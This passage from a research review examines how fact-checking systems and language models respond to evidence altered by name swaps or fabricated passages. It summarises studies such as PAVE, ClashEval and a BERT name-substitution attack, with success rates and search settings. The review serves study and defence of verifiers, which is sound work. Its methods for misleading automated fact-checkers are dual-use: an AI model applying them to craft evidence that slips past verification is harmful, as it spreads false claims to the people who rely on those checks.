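Although the articles are real, the models saw only the name of the outlet and the inserted sentence, and none of the reports contradicted it. The results therefore show how repetition makes models more likely to believe a false claim when nothing contradicts it. They don't show whether removing copies would help a verifier that has both the Costa sentence and several copies of the Hartwick one, although Schuster, Gautam and Markert's experiment suggests that copies have an influence in that case too.

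The software also missed most ordinary dependence between news reports. It recognised only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release, because the journalists had usually added names and figures that were not in the original. It can do little to protect a model that accepts the first report it reads. In a simulation of the same attack, removing copies only reduced the share of copied falsehoods that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted from 75% to 65%.

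## How do language models weigh altered evidence against what they already know?

A language model that learned the true name in training may keep its verdict when somebody changes that name in the evidence. Relying on memory in this way protects a correct verdict, but it also makes the model reject accurate evidence when its memory is wrong or out of date.

A good verifier should resist false evidence and correct its errors when given accurate evidence. In a 2026 test of seven models, the best kept 72% of its confident, correct verdicts when the evidence was false, and the worst kept 30%. None of the seven corrected even half of its confident errors when the evidence was accurate.

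### Swapping the answer in a passage

The standard way to create a conflict between a passage and what a model already knows comes from question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer is a name and replaced that name with another in the passage containing the answer. A model that gives the new name has followed the passage, while one that gives the old name is probably answering from memory.

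According to *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Chen and co-authors extended the method to several passages at once in 2022. When they altered some passages so that they no longer supported an answer, the models largely ignored the change and still gave a name that appeared in the passages.

*ClashEval* (2024) measured cases where only the model's memory was right separately from cases where only the passage was right.

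| Model | Kept its right answer when the passage was wrong | Took the right answer from the passage when its memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 84.1% |

All five models readily accepted a passage's correct answer when their own was wrong, but most were also easily misled by wrong passages. GPT-4o adopted the passage's wrong answer in 61% of the cases where its own had been right. Claude Opus resisted wrong passages best and still accepted right ones about as often as GPT-4o, so a model can resist bad evidence without becoming less open to good evidence.

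### Four states of prior knowledge

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) brought the question to fact-checking with a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation). They used claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and from QuanTemp, a collection of numerical claims.

Each model first gave its verdict on each claim several times without evidence. It counted as confident about a claim if every run gave the same verdict, and as unsure otherwise. Each claim then fell into one of four states: confident and right, confident and wrong, unsure and right, or unsure and wrong.

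The models then read evidence and judged the claim again. The evidence was altered to mislead if the first verdict had been right, and accurate if it had been wrong. Sun and colleagues prompted the models to use both the evidence and their own knowledge, and to answer only "support" or "refute". The researchers scored the answers against real-world truth, so keeping a correct verdict counts as a success here, although it would be an error under FEVER's rules.

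They define three measures:

- The **persistence rate** (PR) is the share of initially right verdicts that stay right after the model reads misleading evidence.
- The **correction rate** (CR) is the share of initially wrong verdicts that become right after it reads accurate evidence.
- The **margin** is CR − (1 − PR), or CR + PR − 1. It subtracts the rate at which false evidence misleads the model from the rate at which true evidence corrects it.

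A model's margin is zero if it ignores all evidence (persistence rate 1, correction rate 0) or follows all evidence (persistence rate 0, correction rate 1). The margin is positive only if the model follows true evidence more often than false evidence.

The margin that Sun and colleagues report for each model is the sum of two margins, one for confident verdicts and one for unsure ones. For DeepSeek-v3 it is

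(0.7170 + 0.4075 − 1) + (0.4405 + 0.6699 − 1) = 0.1245 + 0.1104 ≈ 0.235.

For Llama3-8B, Meta's small 2024 model, the same sum is −0.3925 − 0.2684 ≈ −0.661.

| Model | Confident: PR | Confident: CR | Unsure: PR | Unsure: CR | Reported margin | Pooled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 (2024) | 71.7% | 40.8% | 44.1% | 67.0% | +0.235 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 56.3% | 43.7% | 48.5% | 60.0% | +0.085 | +0.07 |
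| Phi-4 (2024) | 49.4% | 42.8% | 48.8% | 58.6% | −0.004 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 50.6% | 29.8% | 60.8% | 47.4% | −0.115 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 71.6% | 26.4% | 55.8% | 27.3% | −0.190 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 40.2% | 24.7% | 25.3% | 57.6% | −0.521 | −0.33 |
| Llama3-8B (2024) | 30.0% | 30.8% | 33.0% | 40.2% | −0.661 | −0.36 |

Adding the two margins gives unsure verdicts as much weight as confident ones, even though only 7% of DeepSeek-v3's verdicts were unsure. The last column instead applies the formula once to all of a model's claims, using the totals Sun and colleagues report. This shrinks the differences between models, but DeepSeek-v3 still comes first and Llama3-8B last.

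Knowing more didn't make a model harder to mislead. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly from memory, against 64% for DeepSeek-v3, but after misleading evidence both still had the right verdict on about 45% of all claims. Larger models seem harder to mislead, at least in the Llama 3 family, where the 70-billion-parameter version had a margin of about 0.50.

### What a negative margin means

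Sun and colleagues describe Llama3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B as stubborn. That partly fits Mistral-7B, but not Llama3-8B, which abandoned 70% of its confident, correct verdicts when the evidence was false and only 31% of its confident errors when the evidence was true. Neither stubbornness nor gullibility explains this, because both would leave the margin between the two rates near zero.

A more likely explanation is that the false evidence was often clearer than the true evidence. GPT-4o generated the false evidence to mislead, whereas the true evidence was gathered from the web, and some of it doesn't settle the claim. For example, one false claim is that Mitt Romney's health-care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The accurate evidence paired with it covers only Romney's signing of the law and its later use as a blueprint for federal legislation. None of this contradicts the claim,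 so a model that still accepts the claim after reading it hasn't ignored a correction.

A supplementary test supports this reading. On 3,000 health claims from another collection, PUBHEALTH, Llama3-8B corrected 74% of its confident errors and its margin was −0.007. That test also allowed more than two labels, so the comparison isn't exact, but the margin of −0.661 clearly isn't a fixed property of the model.

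Mistral-7B's row needs even more caution. Its verdicts from memory were right on only 15% of the claims, far worse than guessing between two labels, and it gave confident verdicts on only 6% of the claims.

### Swapped names and rewritten evidence

PAVE contains two kinds of false evidence. For the first, GPT-4o identified the entities in the evidence that directly affect the verdict and replaced them one at a time with others of the same type. One passage describes US strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen in March 2025, under the codename Rough Rider, during Donald Trump's second term. The altered version changes four of these details, with the strikes in Oman in March 2026, the codename Iron Stallion and Joe Biden as president.

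For the second kind, GPT-4o wrote "realistic but fabricated evidence" against a true claim or in favour of a false one. All seven models except Llama3-8B resisted the swapped entities better than this rewritten evidence. The difference was particularly large for Mistral-7B, whose persistence rate dropped by 56%.

Rewritten evidence can directly support the wrong verdict, as the tailored passages did in Wu and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o. Swapped entities can also reveal that a passage was altered. In one altered passage, Russian forces enter "Poland's adjacent Cherkasy Oblast" from Germany, although Cherkasy is in Ukraine.

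A model may keep its verdict after some swaps because the altered evidence doesn't support the wrong one. If the evidence against a false claim names Costa, for example, changing Costa to Pedro Lima doesn't necessarily make the evidence support the claim. Three annotators checked 100 altered examples and judged that 90% of the entity swaps pointed towards the intended wrong verdict. For the other 10%, we can't infer much about resistance from an unchanged verdict.

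Sun and colleagues don't specify whether their main results cover swapped entities, rewritten evidence or both, so DeepSeek-v3's 72% can't be treated as a persistence rate for name swaps alone. If the results combine both, most models probably persisted more often against swaps alone than the table shows.

### News from after the training data

The opposite danger is greatest when the world has changed since the model was trained. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's current-events pages for 2024 and 2025. For each model, they selected claims about events after its training data ended that it had misjudged without evidence. They then gave the model accurate evidence for those claims.

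Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected 74% of these true claims, Phi-4 rejected 75%, and DeepSeek-v3 rejected 43%. Llama3-8B, the worst model in the main test, rejected fewer than 3%. These results partly reverse the ranking, but Llama3-8B may have been accepting nearly any claim that came with a passage, which would earn a near-perfect score here because every claim was true.

A model that is reluctant to accept evidence that contradicts what it already knows is less likely to be misled by a substituted name, but more likely to reject accurate news. Without another source, it has little basis for distinguishing altered evidence from accurate news.

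### A remedy based on stability

Sun and colleagues propose choosing between memory and evidence by checking which gives more stable answers. They prompt the model for a verdict K times without evidence and K times with it (K is 5 in the main experiments), and record the probability p that the model assigns to "true" each time.

The instability of a set of runs is

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

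Here p̄ is the average probability, and H measures uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. If every run gives the same probability, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero. Two runs at 0.9 and 0.1 give a JSD of about 0.53, because each run has low uncertainty but their probabilities differ widely.

The method then subtracts the instability with evidence from the instability without it. If the result is below a threshold, which is set on separate data and falls between −0.08 and −0.06, the evidence has made the answers much less stable, so the method returns the verdict from memory. Otherwise it returns the verdict based on the evidence.

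In one case, a claim about school arrests came with misleading evidence. Instability was 0.001 without the evidence and 0.224 with it, so the method kept the original, correct verdict. In another case, about jobs lost to trade agreements, accurate evidence reduced instability from 0.144 to 0.017, and the method accepted the evidence.

The method's gains are modest. Sun and colleagues compared it with up to eight alternatives on six models, using equal amounts of correct and incorrect evidence. The method had the best overall accuracy for four models, beating the next-best alternative by 6.6 percentage points for Mistral-7B, 4.1 for Llama3-8B, 1.5 for Qwen3-32B and 0.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Another method beat it for Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With incorrect evidence, its accuracy was between 51% and 59%, where random guessing would give 50%. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline, a model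 that reads the evidence and answers.

The stability of a model's answers is only a rough guide to their truth. If a false passage leads the model to the same wrong answer every time, the method accepts that answer. A clean, plausible name swap could easily have this effect, particularly when the model's initial confidence was low.

### Changing the names and nothing else

PAVE's edits change several details at once. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of names as part of a larger study, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. In it, a language model arranged true social-media posts to misleadingly suggest that a rumour was true. The name test used 158 rumours from real events of 2014 and 2015, such as the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo.

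Hu and colleagues replaced the real names in finished posts with fictional ones from a fixed list of pairs, leaving every other word unchanged. They also did the reverse, restoring real names to posts that a model had written about fictional ones. Three models then used the posts to estimate the probability that each rumour was true.

| Model | Effect of real names, posts written with real names | Effect of real names, posts written with fictional names | Effect of which set of posts the model read, real names in both |
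|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | −0.002 | −0.012 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | +0.003 | −0.005 | 0.231 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | +0.013 | +0.005 | 0.234 |

The names had almost no effect. Hu and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference below 0.05 was too small to matter, and every difference they found was well below that. The text around the names mattered far more. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 57% of rumours when it read the original posts and 37% when it read posts written from scratch about fictional people. Familiar names did not explain the drop, because acceptance was still only 35% when the real names were restored to the second set.

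The names changed in both the rumour and the posts, so these models were right to keep the same verdict. The result doesn't show that they would detect a name that differed between the claim and the evidence.

The instructions also discouraged the models from relying on memory, since they asked for a judgement of the evidence. When given no posts, Qwen3-8B called 6.3% of the rumours true if asked to use general knowledge and none if asked to use only the evidence. This fits the idea that clear instructions can limit a model's use of what it already knows, although refusing to endorse a claim without any evidence is an easy test.

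### Notes that contradict the new evidence

A model's earlier reasoning, like its memory, can compete with the evidence. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent may keep that text while it reads other sources. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested what happens when the reasoning names one entity and the evidence now names another.

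The researchers used questions that require facts from two paragraphs. For each question, another model suggested a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, and software substituted it throughout the relevant paragraphs. In one example, this changed the birthplace of television host Jimmy Fallon. The researchers kept a pair of original and altered versions only if a checking model gave the expected answer for each, which left 1,100 pairs. Each tested model reasoned about one version and then had to answer from the other.

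Li and colleagues compared two ways of asking a model for the answer. In the first, the model continued directly from its earlier reasoning. In the second, it received that reasoning as text in a new request, with the current evidence last. The table shows the share of conflicts in which the model followed the current evidence, on questions from the HotpotQA dataset.

| Model | Continuing from its reasoning | New request | New request, evidence has the original answer | New request, evidence has the swapped answer |
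|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 24.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 71.7% |
| Gemma4-E4B (2026) | 13.6% | 74.2% | 81.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | 14.1% | 60.1% | 72.7% | 47.5% |

Models gave very different answers depending on how the researchers presented the same reasoning and evidence. For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, most of the difference came from the order of the evidence and reasoning. When the new request put the evidence before the old reasoning, Gemma4-E4B followed the evidence in only 37.8% of conflicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), a larger model, followed the evidence in only 58.4% of conflicts, even in a new request.

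The last two columns show that the models followed the evidence 13 to 25 points more often when it contained the original answer than when it contained the swapped one. This may be because they remembered the original answer from training, but the edited paragraphs could also have contained clues to it, such as part of the old name. Li and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

Telling a fact-checking model to check its notes may not be enough when it finds a correction halfway through its work. Qwen3-14B followed the current evidence in 12.9% of conflicts when given that instruction, slightly less often than without it. It did so in 86.6% of conflicts when it reasoned again from the current evidence, with the old notes marked as possibly wrong. The test used questions rather than claims, so the exact rates may differ for verdicts.

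### Famous names and invented names

When a swap involves a famous person, the model has to weigh its memory against the evidence. If both the original name and its replacement are invented, the model has no memory of the facts, so the test mostly measures whether it compares the claim with the evidence correctly.

| Claim | Altered evidence | What an answer of "supported" could mean |
|---|---|---|
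| Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon. | Buzz Aldrin was the first person to walk on the Moon. | The model relied on memory, or it missed the swap. |
| Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon. | Lena Hartwick was the first person to walk on the Moon. | The same, although the unfamiliar name may make the swap easier to spot. |
| Ana Costa alone reopened the port. | Lena Hartwick alone reopened the port. | The model missed the swap, because it has no memory of either person. |

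PAVE's persistence rate applies to the first two rows because it requires a correct verdict from memory, which a model could give only by luck if the claim is about a mayor who doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues also removed cases where a model declined to give a verdict without evidence, and declining is a sensible response to a claim about an unknown person.

A model can have a prior about a claim even when it has no stored facts about it. When Hu and colleagues asked for verdicts from general knowledge alone, Qwen3-8B gave rumours with fictional names an average probability of 0.006 of being true, compared with 0.064 for the same rumours with real names. Llama-3.1-8B gave 0.161 and 0.229. The models therefore rated these rumours as probably false before seeing any evidence. This prior may be weak, since a single report was usually enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash to accept a claim in Metales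 and colleagues' tests.

How a model weighs altered evidence depends on how much it has learned about the person, not on whether the person is real. If somebody changes the name of an obscure mayor in the evidence, the model has no memory to check it against. High persistence on well-known claims is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle local news. Neither PAVE nor Hu and colleagues' experiment shows how large the difference between famous and obscure people is, because neither compares the two while changing the name only in the evidence.

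## Why does the verdict stay the same?

An unchanged verdict can have several causes. A classifier that reads a long article may give a single name almost no weight. A verifier may ignore the evidence and rely on the claim's wording or on what it learned in training about a famous person. Training can also make a model ignore small edits, including ones that should change the verdict. Each explanation has some experimental support, though most of the models date from before 2023 and two of the main studies used images instead of text.

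### One name among 500 words

Suppose an article classifier gives every word a weight, averages the weights and converts the average into a probability that the article is real. (This is an illustration, not a description of Fakebox's design.) For an article of n words with weights w₁ to wₙ,

s = (1/n) Σ wᵢ and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Ana Costa's name makes up 5 of the port article's 500 words. If replacing it with Lena Hartwick's changes the weight of each of those words by 0.4, the score s changes by 5/500 × 0.4 = 0.004. A probability of 0.70 then changes by about 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.004, or 0.0008. Swapping subject and object does not change the probability at all, because the article still contains the same words.

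Fakebox behaved much like this in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but other designs could produce the same numbers.

In the toy classifier, a name matters more in a short text. If it takes up 2 words of a 20-word statement, the same change in weight moves the probability by about 0.008, ten times as much. A name matters less when the classifier is already confident. At a probability of 0.99, the edit to the 500-word article moves it by only 0.00004. Both effects could help explain why swapping politicians' names flipped more labels on LIAR's short statements than on the Kaggle articles. Another reason, Flores and Hao suggest, is that LIAR's statements are more factual and the Kaggle texts contain more polarising words.

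Flores and Hao built their classifiers on BERT, which takes word order and context into account and could in principle give one name a large effect. They estimated each word's contribution to the Kaggle classifier's output by multiplying the numbers that represent the word by the rate at which the output changes with those numbers. Frequent names such as Trump, Hillary and Obama had average contributions near zero. The 30 words with the most extreme contributions included names that appear only once or twice in the data, such as Sanford and Jody.

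Flores and Hao argue that famous names appear in many kinds of publication, so the classifier can't associate them consistently with real or fake news. That would explain why it responds weakly when one well-known politician replaces another. The analysis is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because an average near zero can also result from large contributions in opposite directions that cancel out, and averages over one or two occurrences tend to be more extreme than averages over hundreds.

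When a name does affect the verdict, the reason may have nothing to do with the facts. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted how often names appeared in real and fake posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Of the 29 posts from 2010 to 2017 that mentioned Donald Trump, 97% were real, but in 2018 only 33% of 144 were. For the footballer Lionel Messi, the share of real posts fell from all 8 to 11% of 95. A classifier trained on the earlier posts could learn that Messi's name signals real news. It would then keep its verdict if an attacker replaced his name with another that appeared mostly in real posts, and might change it if the new name appeared mostly in fake ones, whatever the article said about either person.

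Zhu and colleagues reduced this effect by training a second model on the names alone to learn the associations, then discarding it. This raised the average F1 score of a BERT classifier on the 2018 Weibo posts from 0.760 to 0.771. But because the method makes a classifier less dependent on names, there is no reason to expect the classifier to notice a wrong one.

### Answering from the claim alone

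A trained verifier may have learned to label claims without using the evidence it receives. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and was only about 8 points behind a leading system that used the evidence.

The main reason was that annotators often wrote false claims by inserting a negation. As a result, 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training data were in claims labelled "refuted", as were 90% of the uses of "yet to". World knowledge seems to have contributed less. A simpler claim-only model scored 57.3% with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones, which contain no such knowledge.

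Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set to test whether ordinary verifiers relied on these phrases. For each original claim-evidence pair, they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact. They then combined each claim with each piece of evidence, as in this shortened example.

| Claim | Evidence: Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
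| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Supported | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the evidence scores exactly 50% on the full set of 956 pairs. Schuster and colleagues tested three verifiers trained on FEVER, including NSMN, the leading system at the time. They also retrained two of them with extra weight on examples where a give-away phrase occurs with an unusual label. The scores below exclude "not enough information" cases.

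| Verifier | FEVER | Symmetric test, new pairs | FEVER, re-weighted | Symmetric test, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 84.6% | 61.6% |

The fall of 23 to 28 points shows that FEVER scores greatly overstated how well these verifiers compared claims with evidence, but not that the verifiers ignored the evidence altogether. Schuster and colleagues chose only original pairs that NSMN judged correctly. If the scores cover the three new pairs in each group of four, a version of NSMN that ignored the evidence would have got one of the three right, or 33%. NSMN's actual score of 58.7% would then mean that the evidence often affected its verdict.

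Re-weighting raised the score by only about 3 points. A later method in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) scored 66% at best, still far below ordinary FEVER accuracy. Either these methods don't fully remove the bias, or the give-away phrases are not the only problem.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, dispute that high claim-only scores show a model ignores the evidence. A high score from half the input proves that a model could ignore the other half, but a model given both may still use both. They took 600 examples that a simpler model had labeled correctly from a cue and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed. A RoBERTa model trained on unedited data then gave the new label in roughly three quarters of cases.

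The title is a little too strong, though. RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when an edit turned a neutral premise into one that supported the statement. It was right 76% of the time when an edit turned a supporting premise into a neutral or contradicting one, as a decisive name swap does. Many of the edits also rewrote much of a sentence, which should be easier to notice than one changed name.

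A verifier probably relies more on the claim alone when the evidence was less useful in training. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) found that adding evidence raised RoBERTa's score on FEVER from 61.5% with claims alone to 88.9%. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, where the second text isn't real evidence, the claim-only model did better than the one given both texts. Training on such data does little to reward a model for comparing the two.

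### What the model remembers about a name

A model may rely on facts it associates with a name instead of on the claim's wording. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, using questions about a passage. They replaced the name that answered the question everywhere it appeared, so the new name became the correct answer and the reasoning stayed the same. A model that relied only on the passage should do as well as before.

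The table gives the share of questions that BERT answered exactly right. The real replacement names came mostly from public lists.

| Dataset | Original names | Other real names | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Natural Questions | 64.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| SearchQA | 69.5% | 50.2% | 23.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.4% | 50.4% | 25.4% |

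The large drops are on SearchQA and TriviaQA, whose creators matched questions with passages automatically. Any passage containing the answer's name could qualify, even if it didn't contain the facts needed to answer. Yan and colleagues think models trained on such passages learned to use background knowledge instead, for example by choosing Jack Higgins whenever the question asks for an author and his name appears. In the other three datasets, people marked the answer in the passage, so the passage usually contained the facts needed to answer.

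When Yan and colleagues renamed countries, states and cities in TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 36.3 points, compared with 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. TriviaQA's training set contains only 12,000 place names but 54,000 names of people, so the model may have had less training in handling unfamiliar places. Using a larger version of BERT barely helped.

Replacing a name breaks the link between the name and the facts, and the new name may also be less familiar to the model. When the replacement was an answer from elsewhere in the same test, which kept the name familiar, BERT lost about 16 points on SearchQA and 14 on TriviaQA. Less familiar names lowered the scores further, so a model may mishandle an invented name like Lena Hartwick just because it is unfamiliar.

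The remedy mainly addresses this unfamiliarity. Yan and colleagues further trained SpanBERT, a relative of BERT that was more robust to renaming, to fill in names removed from ordinary text. This raised its accuracy on SearchQA from 57.9% to 59.3% when names were replaced with other real names, and on TriviaQA from 51.9% to 55.5% when they were replaced with random letters. Some of the gains were not statistically significant, and SQuAD scores fell slightly.

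This evidence applies only indirectly to name swaps, because a consistent renaming creates no mismatch. But a model that has learned to answer from remembered facts may also keep its verdict after a swap. Like general-purpose language models, trained verifiers can learn to answer this way from their training data.

Hiding names could stop a verifier from using what it remembers about them, but it must still be able to tell the names apart. *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (Suntwal, Paul and colleagues, 2019) replaced names in FEVER with tags. With plain tags, Costa and Hartwick would both become "person", which erases the swap. With numbered tags, a name in the claim keeps its tag wherever it recurs, and a name found only in the evidence gets a different one. The verifier scored 76.2% with plain tags and 82.3% with numbered ones, close to its 83.4% with the original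 names. On FEVER, the verifier evidently needed names mostly to tell whether the same one appeared in both texts.

### Checking only part of the claim

Some language models may read the evidence and still check too little of it. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested models on claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts, and found that they judged claims more accurately when the evidence didn't allow them than when it did. The paper attributes this to a shortcut in which the model checks only the most prominent condition in the claim before deciding. On existing benchmarks, that one check is enough to reject the bad claims.

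A name swap could go undetected if a model checks only part of a claim. If the claim is "Ana Costa reopened the port on Monday after two years of repairs", a model that checks only the repairs will find them in the altered article and answer "supported". This differs from relying on memory, because the model would change its verdict if the article no longer mentioned the repairs.

### Training that leaves details out

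The standard way of training a classifier gives it no reason to learn everything that determines the right answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

L = −ln p(correct label).

When a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, its loss is about 0.01. If it got there by recognising a newspaper's style, learning who holds which office can reduce the loss by at most that amount.

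*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem with images of handwritten digits. A standard network learned easy clues to the digits and neglected their shapes. In one experiment, the position of a pixel added to each training image revealed the digit. The network made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of the test images, which lacked the pixel. In a second experiment, the background texture revealed the digit in the training images but was assigned at random in the test images, and the error rate was 87.8%.

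Jacobsen and colleagues changed the loss to discourage this. A second classifier was trained to predict the digit from information the first one didn't use, and the loss penalised the network when the second classifier succeeded. For the same type of network, error rates fell from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with shuffled textures.

These are vision results, but text classifiers commonly use the same loss, so the argument also applies to them where an easy clue predicts nearly every label. It fits the Kaggle classifier well, which was almost always right on unedited articles but rarely responded to a swapped name. It fits FEVER less well, because claims alone give only about 62% accuracy there, which leaves a large loss that a verifier can reduce by using the evidence.

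### Hardening against the wrong edits

Developers also often train a model deliberately to keep its answer when an input is slightly altered, to make it more robust. This training assumes that small edits don't change the correct answer, and Tramèr and colleagues examined what happens when they do.

Any simple measure of an edit's size will sometimes fail to match how much the edit changes the meaning. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while a larger change can leave it a 3. If developers make a classifier ignore all edits up to the larger size, it will label the new 5 as a 3. If they set a lower limit, edits above it that leave the digit a 3 can still change the classifier's answer.

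When edits to a few pixels changed the digit people saw in an image, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 80% of the time, while five classifiers hardened against edits agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. Another classifier came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the correct original label on 87% of test images after any alteration within a set limit. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 images by hand within that limit, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now showed a different digit. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data helped, but models hardened against large edits still did worse than one with no hardening.

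A changed name is a very small edit by most measures of text, so the same reasoning should apply. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested it in *Balanced Adversarial Training* on sentence pairs, though with synonyms and antonyms instead of names. They trained RoBERTa to keep its answer when synonyms replaced words. This lowered the success rate of synonym attacks from 31% to 10%, but raised the success rate of attacks that swapped one word for its opposite from 56% to 67%. The side effect was much smaller than in the image tests, and training on both kinds of edit at once avoided it, lowering both rates below those of the ordinary model.

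The risk of changing names in training data depends on which text the developer changes. If the developer changes Costa to Hartwick in both the claim and the evidence and keeps the label, the verifier learns to compare names. If the developer changes the name only in the evidence but keeps the label "supported", the verifier learns that a mismatch doesn't matter.

### Telling the causes apart

A tester has to confirm that the verifier received the altered passage and that no later step changed its answer before looking for a cause inside the verifier. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the system returned "not enough information" for 33 claims even though it had complete evidence that settled them. A separate review step had withheld the verdict in 8 of these cases, and the recorded verdict contradicted the model's reasoning in 5.

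The most informative test is to replace the evidence with an unrelated passage. If the verifier still answers "supported", it wasn't relying on the evidence. Two further changes help distinguish the remaining causes. The table shows the results to expect under each cause when a verifier has kept the verdict "supported" after a name swap that should have changed it.

| Cause | Unrelated evidence | Unrelated evidence, invented names in the claim | Only the altered sentence as evidence |
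|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the claim | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Memory of the name | Supported | Verdict changes | Supported |
| Dilution in a long text | Verdict changes | Verdict changes | Verdict changes |
| Partial checking, or too much invariance | Verdict changes | Verdict changes | Supported |

A tester needs many claims for this, since a single system can have several of these faults. The first column is also easy to misread. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran that test on models for several tasks. Models trained on the inference dataset RTE changed their answer at least 97% of the time, but those trained on MNLI, another inference dataset, did so only 47% to 82% of the time. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of MNLI pairs with no worked examples in its prompt and on 62% with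 three sets of them, even though the examples improved its ordinary accuracy. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model can pass just by noticing that the two texts share few words. A name swap leaves nearly all the shared words in place, so a verifier that passes this test may still miss the swap.

A tester can tell partial checking from too much invariance by shortening the claim until the name is the only detail left to check. If swapping the name now changes the verdict, the model was checking only part of the longer claim. If the verdict still doesn't change, but does in a version of the model from before hardening, the hardening is the likely cause.

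An article classifier has no evidence to replace, but the tester can cut the article down to the altered sentence to check whether the surrounding text was diluting the change. The tester can also put the new name into several unrelated articles. If the score moves the same way every time, the classifier has linked the name to a label and is responding to that rather than to what the article says about the person.

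## Which defences work, and against which edits?

In a 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues counted 53 published attacks on automated fact-checkers and found published defences aimed at only 13 of them. Ten of those 13 attacks alter or invent claims, two alter the evidence, and one produces both. Neither evidence attack swaps a name. One deletes text, and the other adds search results that are on topic but neither support nor refute the claim.

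The count is rough. It includes three claim attacks that the listed defence doesn't directly address, and it leaves out training on VitaminC, which teaches a verifier to respond to a changed fact in the evidence. It also predates the remedies of 2026, but *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, still judges the defences against manipulated evidence insufficient.

Training on altered text has the best results against changed names. Adding a database of facts helped very little in the only test of that approach, and most redesigns of the whole system have never been tested against a simple name swap.

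### Training on questions with the wrong name

In 2020, Welbl and colleagues tested training as a defence for models that answer questions about a passage. Their main model was BERT, trained on SQuAD2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. More than 43,000 of the questions have no answer in the paragraph, so the model also learns to reply "no answer".

In one passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked for Fort Caroline's new name, BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. Software then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer". The passage doesn't mention Oppenheimer, but BERT still answered "San Mateo", with a probability of 99%.

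The software took its replacements from lists of names of the same type, with an average of 5,126 names per list. In the largest search, it tried up to 256 random names at each step, kept the five most promising versions of the question, and repeated this for up to six steps. An attack counted as successful only if

P(old answer | altered question) > P(old answer | original question).

This condition is strict because it excludes cases where the model keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it. But the search makes the model look worse than an ordinary test would, because a question counts as vulnerable if any one of up to 7,680 altered versions succeeds. The error rate therefore measures how often a determined attacker could succeed, and it isn't comparable with results from tests that swap one name once.

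BERT was vulnerable on 54.7% of the questions, and on 34% with a much lighter search of 32 names and one step. Under the same light search, a BERT model trained on an older version of the collection, without unanswerable questions, was vulnerable on 70%. Training on unanswerable questions therefore seems to give some protection by itself, although Welbl and colleagues caution that the right response is poorly defined for a model that never learned to say "no answer".

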